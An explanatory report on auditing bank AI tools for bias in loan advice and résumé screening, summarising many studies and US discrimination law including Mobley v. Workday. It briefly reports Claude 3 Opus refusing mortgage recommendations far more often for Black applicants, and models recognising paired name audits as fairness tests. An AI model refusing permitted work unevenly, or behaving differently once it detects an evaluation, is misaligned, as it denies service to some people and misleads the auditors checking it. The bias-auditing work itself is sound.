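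The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. For applicants with credit scores well below average, the gaps grew to 13.3 and 0.47 percentage points. On an average loan of $334,000, the 0.47-point gap would cost a Black borrower about $34,500 more in interest over 30 years. Black applicants would have needed credit scores about 120 points higher than White applicants to get the same approval rate.

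Hispanic applicants also did worse, but by less than half as much. Applicants aged 70 got slightly fewer approvals and higher rates than applicants aged 30. Men and women did about equally well.

The researchers repeated the main test on other models. All eight they tested suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, but approval rates varied a lot. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of White applicants and 42% of Black ones, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 approved 87% of both. The smaller Llama 3 model approved everyone, so its approvals could not reveal any bias. Claude 3 Opus often refused to answer, and even after up to ten attempts it gave a recommendation for only 74.3% of Black applicants, compared with 99.6% of White ones. A bank that dropped unanswered cases from its results would miss that difference.

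The researchers put "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question to GPT-4 Turbo, which helped a great deal. They also tried telling the model to comply with fair-lending law.

| Instruction to GPT-4 Turbo | Black–White gap in approvals | Black–White gap in interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Use no bias | About 0 | 0.14 points |
| Comply with fair-lending law | About −2.5 points | About 0.25 points |

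The plain instruction also lowered the rates for White applicants by about 0.1 points, so a bank that adds such an instruction should check whether it changes the recommendations in other ways.

These gaps are not predictions for a real lender. American lenders collect applicants' race for later checks but are not allowed to use it in the decision, so a sensible system would not pass it to the model. Bowen and colleagues argue that a stated race should be easy for a model to ignore, and that subtler signals may be harder to correct. They tested the instruction only on applications that stated the applicant's race, so that result may not carry over to a real lender either.

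GPT-4 Turbo also matched the real lenders' decisions only about as well as a program that approved every application would have. Its recommendations agreed with the lenders' decisions for 92.3% of applications, and the lenders had approved about 92%. However, the model was given made-up credit scores and much less information than the lenders had.

### Loans and trust in newer models

It is unclear whether current models still show the racial gap in mortgage recommendations. The 2024 results differed a lot between versions of GPT, so it isn't safe to assume that a newer model has the same gap or that it has none. GPT-5.2's investment advice barely changed with a race label. This is mildly reassuring, but advising customers on stocks is a different task from deciding whether to lend to them.

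A study from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem comes closer to that task, although it did not test race. When BFHU announced it in April 2026, in *Do you feel ‘judged’ by AI?*, it referred to AI that shapes who receives loans. The paper, Lerman and Dover's *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (2025), is about five more personal decisions. In the loan scenario, the user has a friend who wants to start a business. The prompt gives the friend's age, gender and religion and describes the friend as high or low in competence, kindness and integrity. The model first comments on the friend's chances, then suggests how much to lend, and then fills in a questionnaire about how trustworthy the friend seems.

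Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, each judged 144 versions of the friend. They judged every version 12 times for each of the five decisions, for a total of 43,200 simulations. About 1,000 people answered the same questions.

Both the models and the people generally favoured competent and honest friends. But most of the models also suggested lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. The models suggested lending about $2,000 to $14,000 more to a Jewish friend than to a Christian one, depending on the model. They tended to favour older people in decisions about money, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had treated 70-year-old mortgage applicants slightly worse. When the decision was about a senior manager, age, gender and religion made little difference. A bank therefore can't assume that a test result for one decision holds for another.

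Lerman and Dover conclude that the models were more biased than people, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the models were biased at all. Each model made 1,728 judgements about the loan, while only about 200 people made one each. People's answers were also much less consistent, so a bias of the same size would be harder to detect in the human data.

The $5,000 figure may also leave out part of the gap, because the regression compares men and women whom the model rated as equally competent, kind and honest. If a model lent women less because it rated them as less competent, the regression would not count that difference as an effect of gender. The descriptions of men and women were identical except for gender, so a bank running such a test can compare the average loans instead.

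### A test for open-ended advice

A bank can start with real customer questions, provided it knows which group each writer belongs to. It should remove questions that reveal the group, such as any that mention "my wife". It then writes a version of each remaining question with each group label and sends them all through the real product. Every version should state the same income, savings, debts and age. If the product often has to answer without those facts, the bank can separately test what the assistant assumes about each group.

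As in other paired tests, the label should be a cue that the product would receive in real use. Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024), in *Implicit bias in LLMs*, signalled gender to GPT-4 through professions that people associate with men or women. Professions are realistic cues, but they also indicate something about pay and job security, which can change the right advice.

The next step is to turn each reply into numbers.

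| Task | What to extract |
|---|---|
| Savings | Months of expenses to keep in cash, share of income to save |
| Investments | Share in stock funds, share in single stocks and crypto, yearly fees of named products |
| Borrowing | Whether to borrow, how much, for how long and at what rate |
| Loan applications, for staff | Approve or refuse, amount, interest rate, risks listed, extra documents requested |

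For all four tasks, the bank should also count refusals, questions back to the customer and suggestions to speak to a human adviser.

A second model can do the extraction, but the bank should withhold the label and first remove words such as "as a woman" from the reply, because either could bias the second model. If a reply contains only "consider some stocks", the model should record "no figure", since a guess could create a gap or hide one. The bank should have people check a sample, and should repeat the extraction several times for some replies. In the American study, repeating only the extraction changed the stock share by about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 6.5 when GPT-5.2 also wrote new advice.

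The bank can now separate the effect of the label from the effect of the question. Suppose the assistant recommends holding the following average percentages in stocks.

| | Labelled "man" | Labelled "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Men's questions | 62.0% | 61.6% |
| Women's questions | 61.0% | 60.2% |

The label lowers the stock share by an average of 0.6 points: 0.4 on men's questions and 0.8 on women's. With the same label, women's questions lower the share by an average of 1.2 points compared with men's, either 1.0 or 1.4 depending on the label. The two averages add up to the 1.8-point difference between the top left and bottom right cells. Since women send the women's questions, the label's effect on them is 0.8 points, which the average of 0.6 understates.

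The bank should also send the questions without any label. Suppose the assistant then recommends 1.6 points less stock in answer to women's questions than to men's, compared with 1.2 points less when both had the same label. The extra 0.4 points would suggest that the assistant was guessing the writer's gender and acting on the guess, since a clear label leaves it less to guess.

That still leaves the 1.2 points, which could come from different goals or only from different wording. To find out, someone who doesn't know the writer's gender fills in a short form for each question with the customer's facts, goal, time horizon and attitude to risk. The bank then has each question rewritten in the same plain style from the form alone. If the gap between men's and women's questions disappears, the assistant was responding to the wording. If it remains, it comes from what the customers said about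 their money and goals, and the bank can check whether the advice suits them. (The form must have room for requests like "I want a certificate of deposit", or the rewriting will delete a real preference.)

If repeated replies vary by 6.5 points, as GPT-5.2's did, a test needs about 2,300 pairs to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a label effect of 0.54 points. Running each version of a question five times and averaging the results reduces this to roughly 450 different questions, as long as the label has a similar effect on all of them.

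For loan applications, the bank should include many borderline cases, because the gaps in the mortgage audit were largest for weaker applicants. It should also test how the assistant's summaries affect loan officers' decisions. Two summaries may both recommend approval while one lists three risks and the other lists one. If loan officers who don't know about the test refuse more applications when the summary lists three risks, the wording alone has changed who gets a loan.

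## Testing tools that screen job applicants

Screening tools are easier to test than financial advice because each applicant either reaches the next stage or doesn't. Researchers have published many audits, but the results conflict. Software that ranks résumés by comparing vectors strongly favored White-sounding names over Black-sounding ones. Chat models released from 2024 on have more often slightly favored Black-sounding names, and name-based audits of the newest models mostly find gaps that chance could explain. A bank needs to know how its own tool works before applying any of these results to it.

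### Ranking, scoring and deciding

Some tools turn the job advert and each résumé into vectors, then rank the résumés by their cosine similarity to the advert. The recruiter reads those at the top of the list. The applicant's name, like the rest of the résumé's text, slightly changes the vector. Software that only produces vectors doesn't write answers, so it can't refuse a request or use reasoning to avoid a stereotype, as some chat models do.

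A small drop in a résumé's similarity score can keep the applicant from getting an interview. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the bank interviews the 100 with the highest scores. Changing the name on one résumé lowers its score from 0.712 to 0.710, and 12 other applicants have scores between those two figures. If the résumé was in 95th place, it falls to 107th, and the applicant no longer gets an interview.

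Other tools ask a language model to score each applicant, for instance from 0 to 100, and the employer sets a cut-off. Models tend to give round numbers, so changing an applicant's name usually leaves the score the same. Occasionally, though, it lowers the score from 80 to 75, which puts the applicant below a cut-off of 80.

Tools can also have the model answer yes or no. Bias then changes the result only for borderline applicants, so a model that approves or rejects nearly everyone will have a small gap in approval rates between groups.

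The format also affects how well a tool identifies good applicants. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four models 210 résumés in six formats. Numerical scores generally separated better qualifications from worse ones more reliably than pass-or-fail judgements did.

### Vector ranking

The best-known evidence on vector ranking comes from a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan, which they summarised for the Brookings Institution in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025). They put 80 different names on each of 554 résumés, 20 for each combination of Black or White and male or female. They then used three open models to compare the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, including accountants and auditors. For each model and occupation, they selected the 10% of résumés most similar to the job descriptions and tested whether one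 group appeared among them significantly more often than another.

White-associated names did better in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names did worst: they never did better than White men's names, and did better than Black women's in only 14.8% of tests.

These percentages are shares of tests, not of people. A test in which White names were slightly ahead counts the same as one in which they were far ahead, provided both differences were significant. A bank therefore can't use the 85.1% figure to work out how many more Black applicants such a tool would reject.

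The choice of names may explain part of the result. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to imitate the American population. A model that placed résumés with rare names further from job adverts would also have seemed to prefer White applicants. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Black women's names were about as rare as Black men's and still did better in two thirds of the tests. The reason for a lower ranking also makes little difference to an applicant with a rare name.

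### Scores out of 100

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest audit of scoring. The researchers generated about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions and added a name that signalled race and sex. The groups were therefore equally qualified on average, so the researchers could compare their average scores without matched pairs.

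The first version of the study tested only GPT-3.5. The table compares each group with White men. The right-hand column shows results for an employer that advances everyone who scores at least 80, about 35% of all applicants.

| Group | Difference in score | Difference in chance of advancing |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
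| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

A difference of 0.30 points on a 100-point scale can still affect who is hired. GPT-3.5 mostly gave multiples of five, so the same difference would result if about 6% of Black men scored five points lower than they would have with a White name (0.30 / 5 = 0.06). If the cutoff is 80, an applicant whose score drops from 80 to 75 loses the job.

Black men scored 0.30 points lower than White men, but Black women scored 0.16 points higher than White women. A test of race alone would have missed these differences almost completely, because they average out to −0.07 points, which could be due to chance.

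The researchers later repeated the test on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers' own article for VoxDev, reports that all five models, including the one tested first, gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men. It suggests that developers may have "overcompensated" for some biases while introducing others. All five models are old now, and the résumés were simpler than real ones.

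### Fourteen models, yes or no

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the field experiments on human employers more closely. They wrote four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real American adverts for entry-level jobs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Every model judged all 24,024 pairs.

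The researchers told the model in the prompt that it was a hiring manager and had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. They set the temperature to zero so that the model always gave its most likely answer. To test for gender bias, they used 48,048 pairs, each made up of a man and a woman whose names signalled the same race.

In the table, a positive gap favours White applicants or men, and a negative gap favours Black applicants or women. "Unclear" marks gaps that chance could explain. The share of yes answers comes from the test of race.

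| Model | Released | Yes answers | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (unclear) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (unclear) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (unclear) |
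| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (unclear) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
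| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only one of the 14 models tested that clearly favoured White applicants or men. It approved 91% of applicants overall, rejecting about 8% of those with White names and 10% of those with Black names. Nine of the 13 later models clearly favoured Black applicants, but the results for two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested, which leaves seven.

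Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. Their claim about the newer models is well supported, since the 13 models come from eight developers. Their claim about the older models is based on GPT-3.5-turbo alone, and other researchers got different results from GPT-3.5. It gave women higher scores than men in the test by An and colleagues. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two studies of résumé screening with the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found none.

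Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. That fits Wang, Shen and Thaler's finding that post-training increased models' preference for women and Black candidates. But Gao and colleagues didn't test any base models, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap on race or gender, but it gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,775 pairs (7.4% of the total). It favored the White applicant in 871 of these pairs and the Black applicant in 904, so the differences almost cancelled out. The two applicants in each pair were equally qualified, but one lost an interview because of a name or leftover randomness in the model. A bank should therefore check how many pairs receive different answers, as well as the overall gap.

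GPT-oss-120b was even more erratic. In about six out of ten pairs where at least one applicant got a yes, the other got a no. Its share of yes answers was 13% in the test of race but 45% in the test of gender, although the adverts were the same and the applicants similar. Gao and colleagues do not explain this difference, so the small gaps found for GPT-oss-120b deserve less weight than those for the other models.

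### The newest models

Audits that use names have found little bias in models released later in 2026. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5. They put 40 names on profiles, 12 each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked the models to rate applicants, make yes-or-no decisions about them or rank them four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

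The ranking test allowed ties, and the models always gave the four candidates equal ranks when only their names differed. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence of how the models treat race. When the models were asked afterwards what such a request was for, 89% of their answers described it as a fairness or bias test.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore mixed the names among profiles of different quality, so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. The models then described only 2% of the requests as fairness tests. In hiring, the average ranks of profiles with Black and White names differed by less than a hundredth of a place. Being listed first raised a profile's average rank by about a tenth of a place.

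This is good evidence against a large bias based on names in these five models, though it relies on only 12 hiring profiles. The researchers also planted biases of known size in the triage rankings to check their method. It reliably detected differences of a quarter of a place or more, but not smaller ones.

In even newer models, randomness may be a bigger problem than bias. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 résumés on seven criteria, such as skills and experience. They ranked the résumés within groups of 41 to 65 applicants from the same occupation, and repeated the scoring and ranking seven times with the same input. In any one run, an average of 30% of the applicants on GPT-6 Luna's usual five-person shortlist failed to make the top five, compared with 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

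Neither model's scores changed significantly with gender, ethnicity or origin, whether the résumé stated the group or only implied it through a name. For GPT-6 Luna this is weak evidence of fairness, because its scores varied so much between runs that the test could have missed a small bias. An applicant who misses the shortlist because of this random variation has reason to complain even if the model is unbiased.

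Ul Haq and colleagues also tested two "decision models", JEV and Laya, which give probabilities for a fixed set of answers and don't write text. JEV's scores hardly varied between runs, so the researchers could detect very small differences between groups, the largest of which was 0.37 points out of 100. Laya's scores didn't vary at all between runs, but adding a name or a stated group to a résumé pushed between 12% and 24% of the top five off the shortlist. This happened to White and male candidates as well as to others. A vendor's assurance that its tool is perfectly consistent therefore doesn't show that the tool ignores names.

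Results look different when the application states the applicant's group. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models from 12 developers to rate an applicant for a manager's job from 0 to 100. Each prompt described the applicant, for example as a young Black woman with a degree. Black applicants scored 1.14 points higher than White applicants, and all 18 models favoured them. Women scored 0.37 points higher than men.

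The study's title is a little misleading about the cause of the score gap. White men without degrees scored 3.66 points lower than Black women with degrees, but the degree alone accounted for about 2.1 of those points, and an employer may have good reasons to value a degree. The average rating was 94.7, so most cut-offs would have let nearly everyone through, but a tool that ranked applicants by these ratings could still reject someone over a one-point difference.

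*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) describes an audit designed to provoke bias in three current models by using weaker candidates, casually worded prompts and talk of "culture fit". Bias by race and gender stayed very small, even though the models did respond to real differences in candidate quality. The one open model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status. The models also seemed to prefer more experienced candidates, but most of this apparent preference came from how the researchers built the résumés.

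*AgentFairBench* (2026), which covers agents that make hiring, lending and triage decisions, reports that four of 34 comparisons remained significant after correction. The newest results are reassuring about names, but they don't rule out discrimination.

### Older applicants and repeated rejection

The most consistent bias in recent models may be against older people, though most audits test only race and gender. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. Each model saw a vacancy and two short applicant profiles and had to choose one applicant. The study changed the name and graduation year on one profile to signal a person's race, sex and age, either under 35 or over 45. It covered 76 occupations and ran every comparison 20 times, ten with the profiles in each order.

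In the base models, an earlier graduation year lowered an applicant's chance of being chosen by about 2 percentage points on average. After post-training, the penalty was about 3.6 points larger. It grew in eight of the ten models, and in the post-trained versions it ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points. Post-training also moved the average slightly in favour of Black applicants, but two models accounted for nearly all of that change.

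For one model family, Olmo, the researchers could test copies saved between the stages of post-training. The age penalty rose from 5 to 10 points when the model learned from example answers, and barely changed afterwards. That stage also improved the matching of applicants' skills to the vacancy the most, so removing it would make the tool worse at screening applicants.

The profiles didn't list past jobs, so a model might treat a 1996 graduate as having had a slow career if they have the same title as a recent graduate. That could explain part of the penalty but wouldn't make it fair.

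Bone and colleagues also tested whether different models reject the same applicants. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time. About 1% of applicants would have been excluded if each model had decided by a coin toss, and about half if all ten had always agreed. The actual share was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones.

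Most of this agreement is unrelated to age, sex or race. Post-trained models respond more strongly to how well a person's skills and previous title match the vacancy, and a poorly matched applicant should expect several rejections. But older applicants did worse than equally qualified younger ones. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older profiles and 14.5% of the younger ones.

The exact exclusion rates depend heavily on the method. When the models rated applicants one at a time from 1 to 10, the rates for the post-trained models rose to between 47% and 55%, depending on the group, and older applicants still did worse. The main experiment also used the same rival every time, whereas a real job seeker competes with different people at each employer.

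Several banks buy screening software from the same few vendors, such as HireVue and Eightfold. Field experiments found that discrimination varied widely between employers, so an applicant rejected by one company because of their name could do better at the next. If ten banks use tools with the same bias, applying to another bank helps less. No bank can tell from its own callback gap that others share its bias. Bone and colleagues suggest that regulators run standard audits across companies and compare the results.

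### Why the audits disagree

The age of the model explains some of the conflict, but a single model can also favour women in one test and men in another. In the yes-or-no test, GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 percentage points. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), it estimated that men would earn $899 more than women with the same work history, education and skills.

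The two studies measured different outputs and used different cues. Keita and colleagues changed the name, title and pronouns on 2,484 résumés, and described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". All five models they tested, which are fairly old, estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. When the descriptions were the same, the name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate for men in some models but not in others. A bank that uses a tool both to shortlist people and to suggest salaries needs to test both uses.

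Chupilkin found a preference for Black applicants while Vohra and Ravikiran found none, probably because the two studies indicated race differently. Models recognise race much more reliably when it is stated than when a name implies it. But the studies tested only some of the same models, so this may not be the only reason.

Comparing a named résumé with a nameless one can also mislead. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant for a job dealing with fraud lower when the résumé had a name, whether the name was Black, Hispanic or White. A tester who had compared only Black-named résumés with nameless ones would have mistaken this for racial bias.

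A model can show bias in a realistic test that it doesn't show with a bare prompt. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that assertive, stereotypically masculine wording in job adverts lowered six open models' scores for women. A bank should therefore test its tool with the adverts it publishes.

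Audits also miss discrimination against groups they don't test separately. The study that found no racial or gender bias in GPT-3.5 did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation. Black men's lower scores barely showed in the average for all Black applicants. A test without graduation years would not have revealed the age penalty.

Some apparent biases come from mistakes in the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants seemed to score about 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale. They then found that their program had given the Black names weaker applications in that part of the test. When both groups had the same applications, the difference disappeared.

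### What to conclude about a vendor's tool

The reassuring results for new chat models do not apply to a tool that ranks applicants by vectors. The strongest evidence on that method, from a study of old models, points to a large preference for White and male names. A newer model might do better, but the bank should ask for evidence that it does. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that an audit is still needed after a switch to language models, although what needs auditing changes.

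A tool that runs on an older chat model needs the same caution, but the bank shouldn't assume it knows which group the model favours. GPT-3.5 favoured men when it answered yes or no and women when it gave scores, so the bank has to test the model the way the vendor uses it.

Many tools could combine several methods. Suppose a vendor's software ranks 10,000 applicants using vectors, keeps the top 500 and sends those to a new chat model for scoring. A bank that tested only the chat model would learn nothing about the 9,500 applicants who never reached it. The bank should ask which model and version handles each step, and at what point recruiters can no longer see an applicant.

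A bank should test a ranking tool with the design used by Ul Haq and colleagues. It takes a real pool of applicants, changes the name on one résumé, leaves the other applications unchanged and records that résumé's new rank. It then repeats this with other names and résumés. It should also run the unchanged pool several times. If 18% of a shortlist changes between identical runs, an 18% change after adding Black names means little until the bank compares it with the change after adding White names.

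A test is valid only for the version of the tool the bank tested. A vendor that replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o-mini, perhaps without telling its clients, would have changed a gap of 2.12 points in favour of White applicants into one of 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants. If a vendor won't say which model it uses, the bank can still test the tool from outside, but it won't know when to repeat the test.

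### Is a reversed gap a problem?

Gao and colleagues argue that a preference for Black applicants is no better than a preference for White ones, because a screening tool should treat equally qualified people equally. A White man who loses an interview because of his name has done nothing to deserve it, and the advantages other White men have had elsewhere don't help him.

The opposing view is that a tool that favors Black applicants may make the final result fairer if human recruiters discriminate against them later in the hiring process. An and colleagues make a similar point about gender, writing that such systems have "the potential to mitigate the gender bias" of human employers.

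A rough calculation shows how far this could work. Suppose a tool screens applicants first, and recruiters then contact 25.1% of the remaining White applicants and 23.0% of the remaining Black applicants, the rates that Kline, Rose and Walters found at large American companies. The results for three of the models that Gao and colleagues tested would be as follows.

| Screening model | White applicants contacted | Black applicants contacted |
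|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.6% | 18.0% |

Llama 3.1 8B, which favored Black applicants the most, would almost cancel out the recruiters' bias. The other two models would barely reduce it. The calculation also assumes that the tool's output doesn't influence recruiters, which is doubtful. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions.

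The possibility that a tool's bias offsets human discrimination is a weak reason to leave the tool alone. Human discrimination varies widely between companies, so the same bias would be too small at one bank and unfair to White applicants at another where recruiters treat everyone equally. Nobody chose the size of the bias, and it can change with the next version of the model. It also doesn't help everyone who faces discrimination from people, since recent models, like people, tend to mark down older applicants.

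Still, the argument is a good reason for a bank to examine its whole hiring process before it corrects the tool. If the tool's preference has been hiding a bias among the bank's recruiters, removing that preference will lower the share of Black applicants who get a job. The bank would then need to address its recruiters' decisions as well.

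## Judging a measured difference against the law

Whether a gap between groups is unlawful depends mostly on what the system was deciding and which kind of test found the gap. In the United States, the federal government now opposes disparate impact claims, but job applicants can still bring them. The European Union has postponed its special duties for hiring and credit systems, but its older discrimination laws already apply to those systems.

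### What each kind of test can prove

A paired test can provide evidence of disparate treatment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on job discrimination, forbids employers to discriminate against anyone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts generally take "because of" to mean that the outcome would have been different without the characteristic. If a tool reliably advances an application signed "Greg" and rejects the same application signed "Jamal", the name changed the outcome. The law sets no minimum size for the difference in treatment, and the bank can't defend itself by pointing out that other Black applicants did well.

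Intent is the harder question, because a claim of disparate treatment normally requires a discriminatory motive, and a bank that bought its tool from a vendor may not have had one. Courts have not settled whether a difference in a model's output based on a person's name counts as the employer's motive. A bank that keeps using the tool after seeing a test result that shows such a difference is probably in a weaker position than one that never knew.

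A comparison of outcomes for real applicants bears on disparate impact. It shows how many people from each group got through, but not why.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual measure of disparate impact in hiring comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted them with three other federal agencies in 1978. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

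Suppose a bank's tool advances 50% of group A and 45% of group B. The ratio is

45 / 50 = 0.9

so the tool passes. But if 10,000 people from each group apply, 5,000 advance from group A and 4,500 from group B, which is 500 fewer. The gap is about seven times its standard error, so chance can't explain it.

With small numbers, the rule is too strict rather than too lenient. If ten people from each group apply and the tool advances five from one and three from the other, the ratio is 0.6 and the tool fails, although a difference of two people could easily be due to chance. Under the Guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 doesn't make a tool lawful, because a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. A larger difference may not count if it rests on very few people.

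Field experiments on human employers show that the rule can miss discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates of 6.45% and 9.65% give a ratio of 0.67, which fails. At the large companies that Kline, Rose and Walters studied, the rates of 23.0% and 25.1% give a ratio of 0.92, which passes even though the names alone caused the gap. All the racial gaps that Gao and colleagues found in 14 language models would also pass. The largest, from Llama 3.1 8B, gives a ratio of about 0.93.

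The result also depends on whether one counts successes or failures. If a tool advances 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of success rates is 0.92, but the tool rejects the second group five times as often.

### Hiring under federal law

A lawsuit over disparate impact goes through three steps, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. The applicants first have to show that a particular practice, such as the screening tool, causes the difference. The bank then has to show that the tool is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity". If the bank shows this, the applicants can still win by proving that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact, such as a different model.

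The Supreme Court first accepted such claims in 1971, in a case against Duke Power, which required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for some jobs. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the work.

The federal government now wants to make these claims harder to win. In April 2025, President Trump directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions based on race.

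The Office of Legal Counsel accepts disparate impact only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. In its view, an employer needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap, and that their proposed alternative works equally well and costs no more. Under this view, a bank with any plausible reason for using its tool would probably win at the second step.

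The opinion does not change the statute, however. It lacks the force of law, and employers can still face liability for disparate impact, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. It also does not cover age claims, which fall under a separate law, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. This matters for banks because recent audits found that the most consistent bias was a penalty for older applicants.

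The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The proposal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The three steps would remain in Title VII, and private applicants and state agencies could still use them. A bank would mainly lose the official method for proving that a tool is related to the job. The National Law Review therefore advises employers to keep records of how they validated their hiring methods.

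### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on AI screening is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Workday makes hiring software that more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Workday denies discriminating and says its technology looks only at qualifications.

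Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, rather than the employers, so the court first had to decide whether a vendor can be liable. Because Workday does not recruit candidates, Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that it is an employment agency. She accepted that it could be liable as its customers' agent, since they had plausibly given it the work of rejecting and advancing applicants, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

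In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to bring their age claims together, and more than 15,000 have since joined. Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no right to sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts agree, HR Dive reported, but neither covers California. Lin let the claims proceed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

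*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes her ruling of 22 June 2026, which extended the case under California law. She decided that the state's employment law can apply even to people who live and applied for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday would be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable for theirs.

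Lin also allowed a claim that the tools screen people out using proxies for disability, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. She dismissed an Asian American applicant's race claim and a theory that Workday was liable for using the tools to hire its own staff. The plaintiffs had added both without permission, so she did not rule on their merits.

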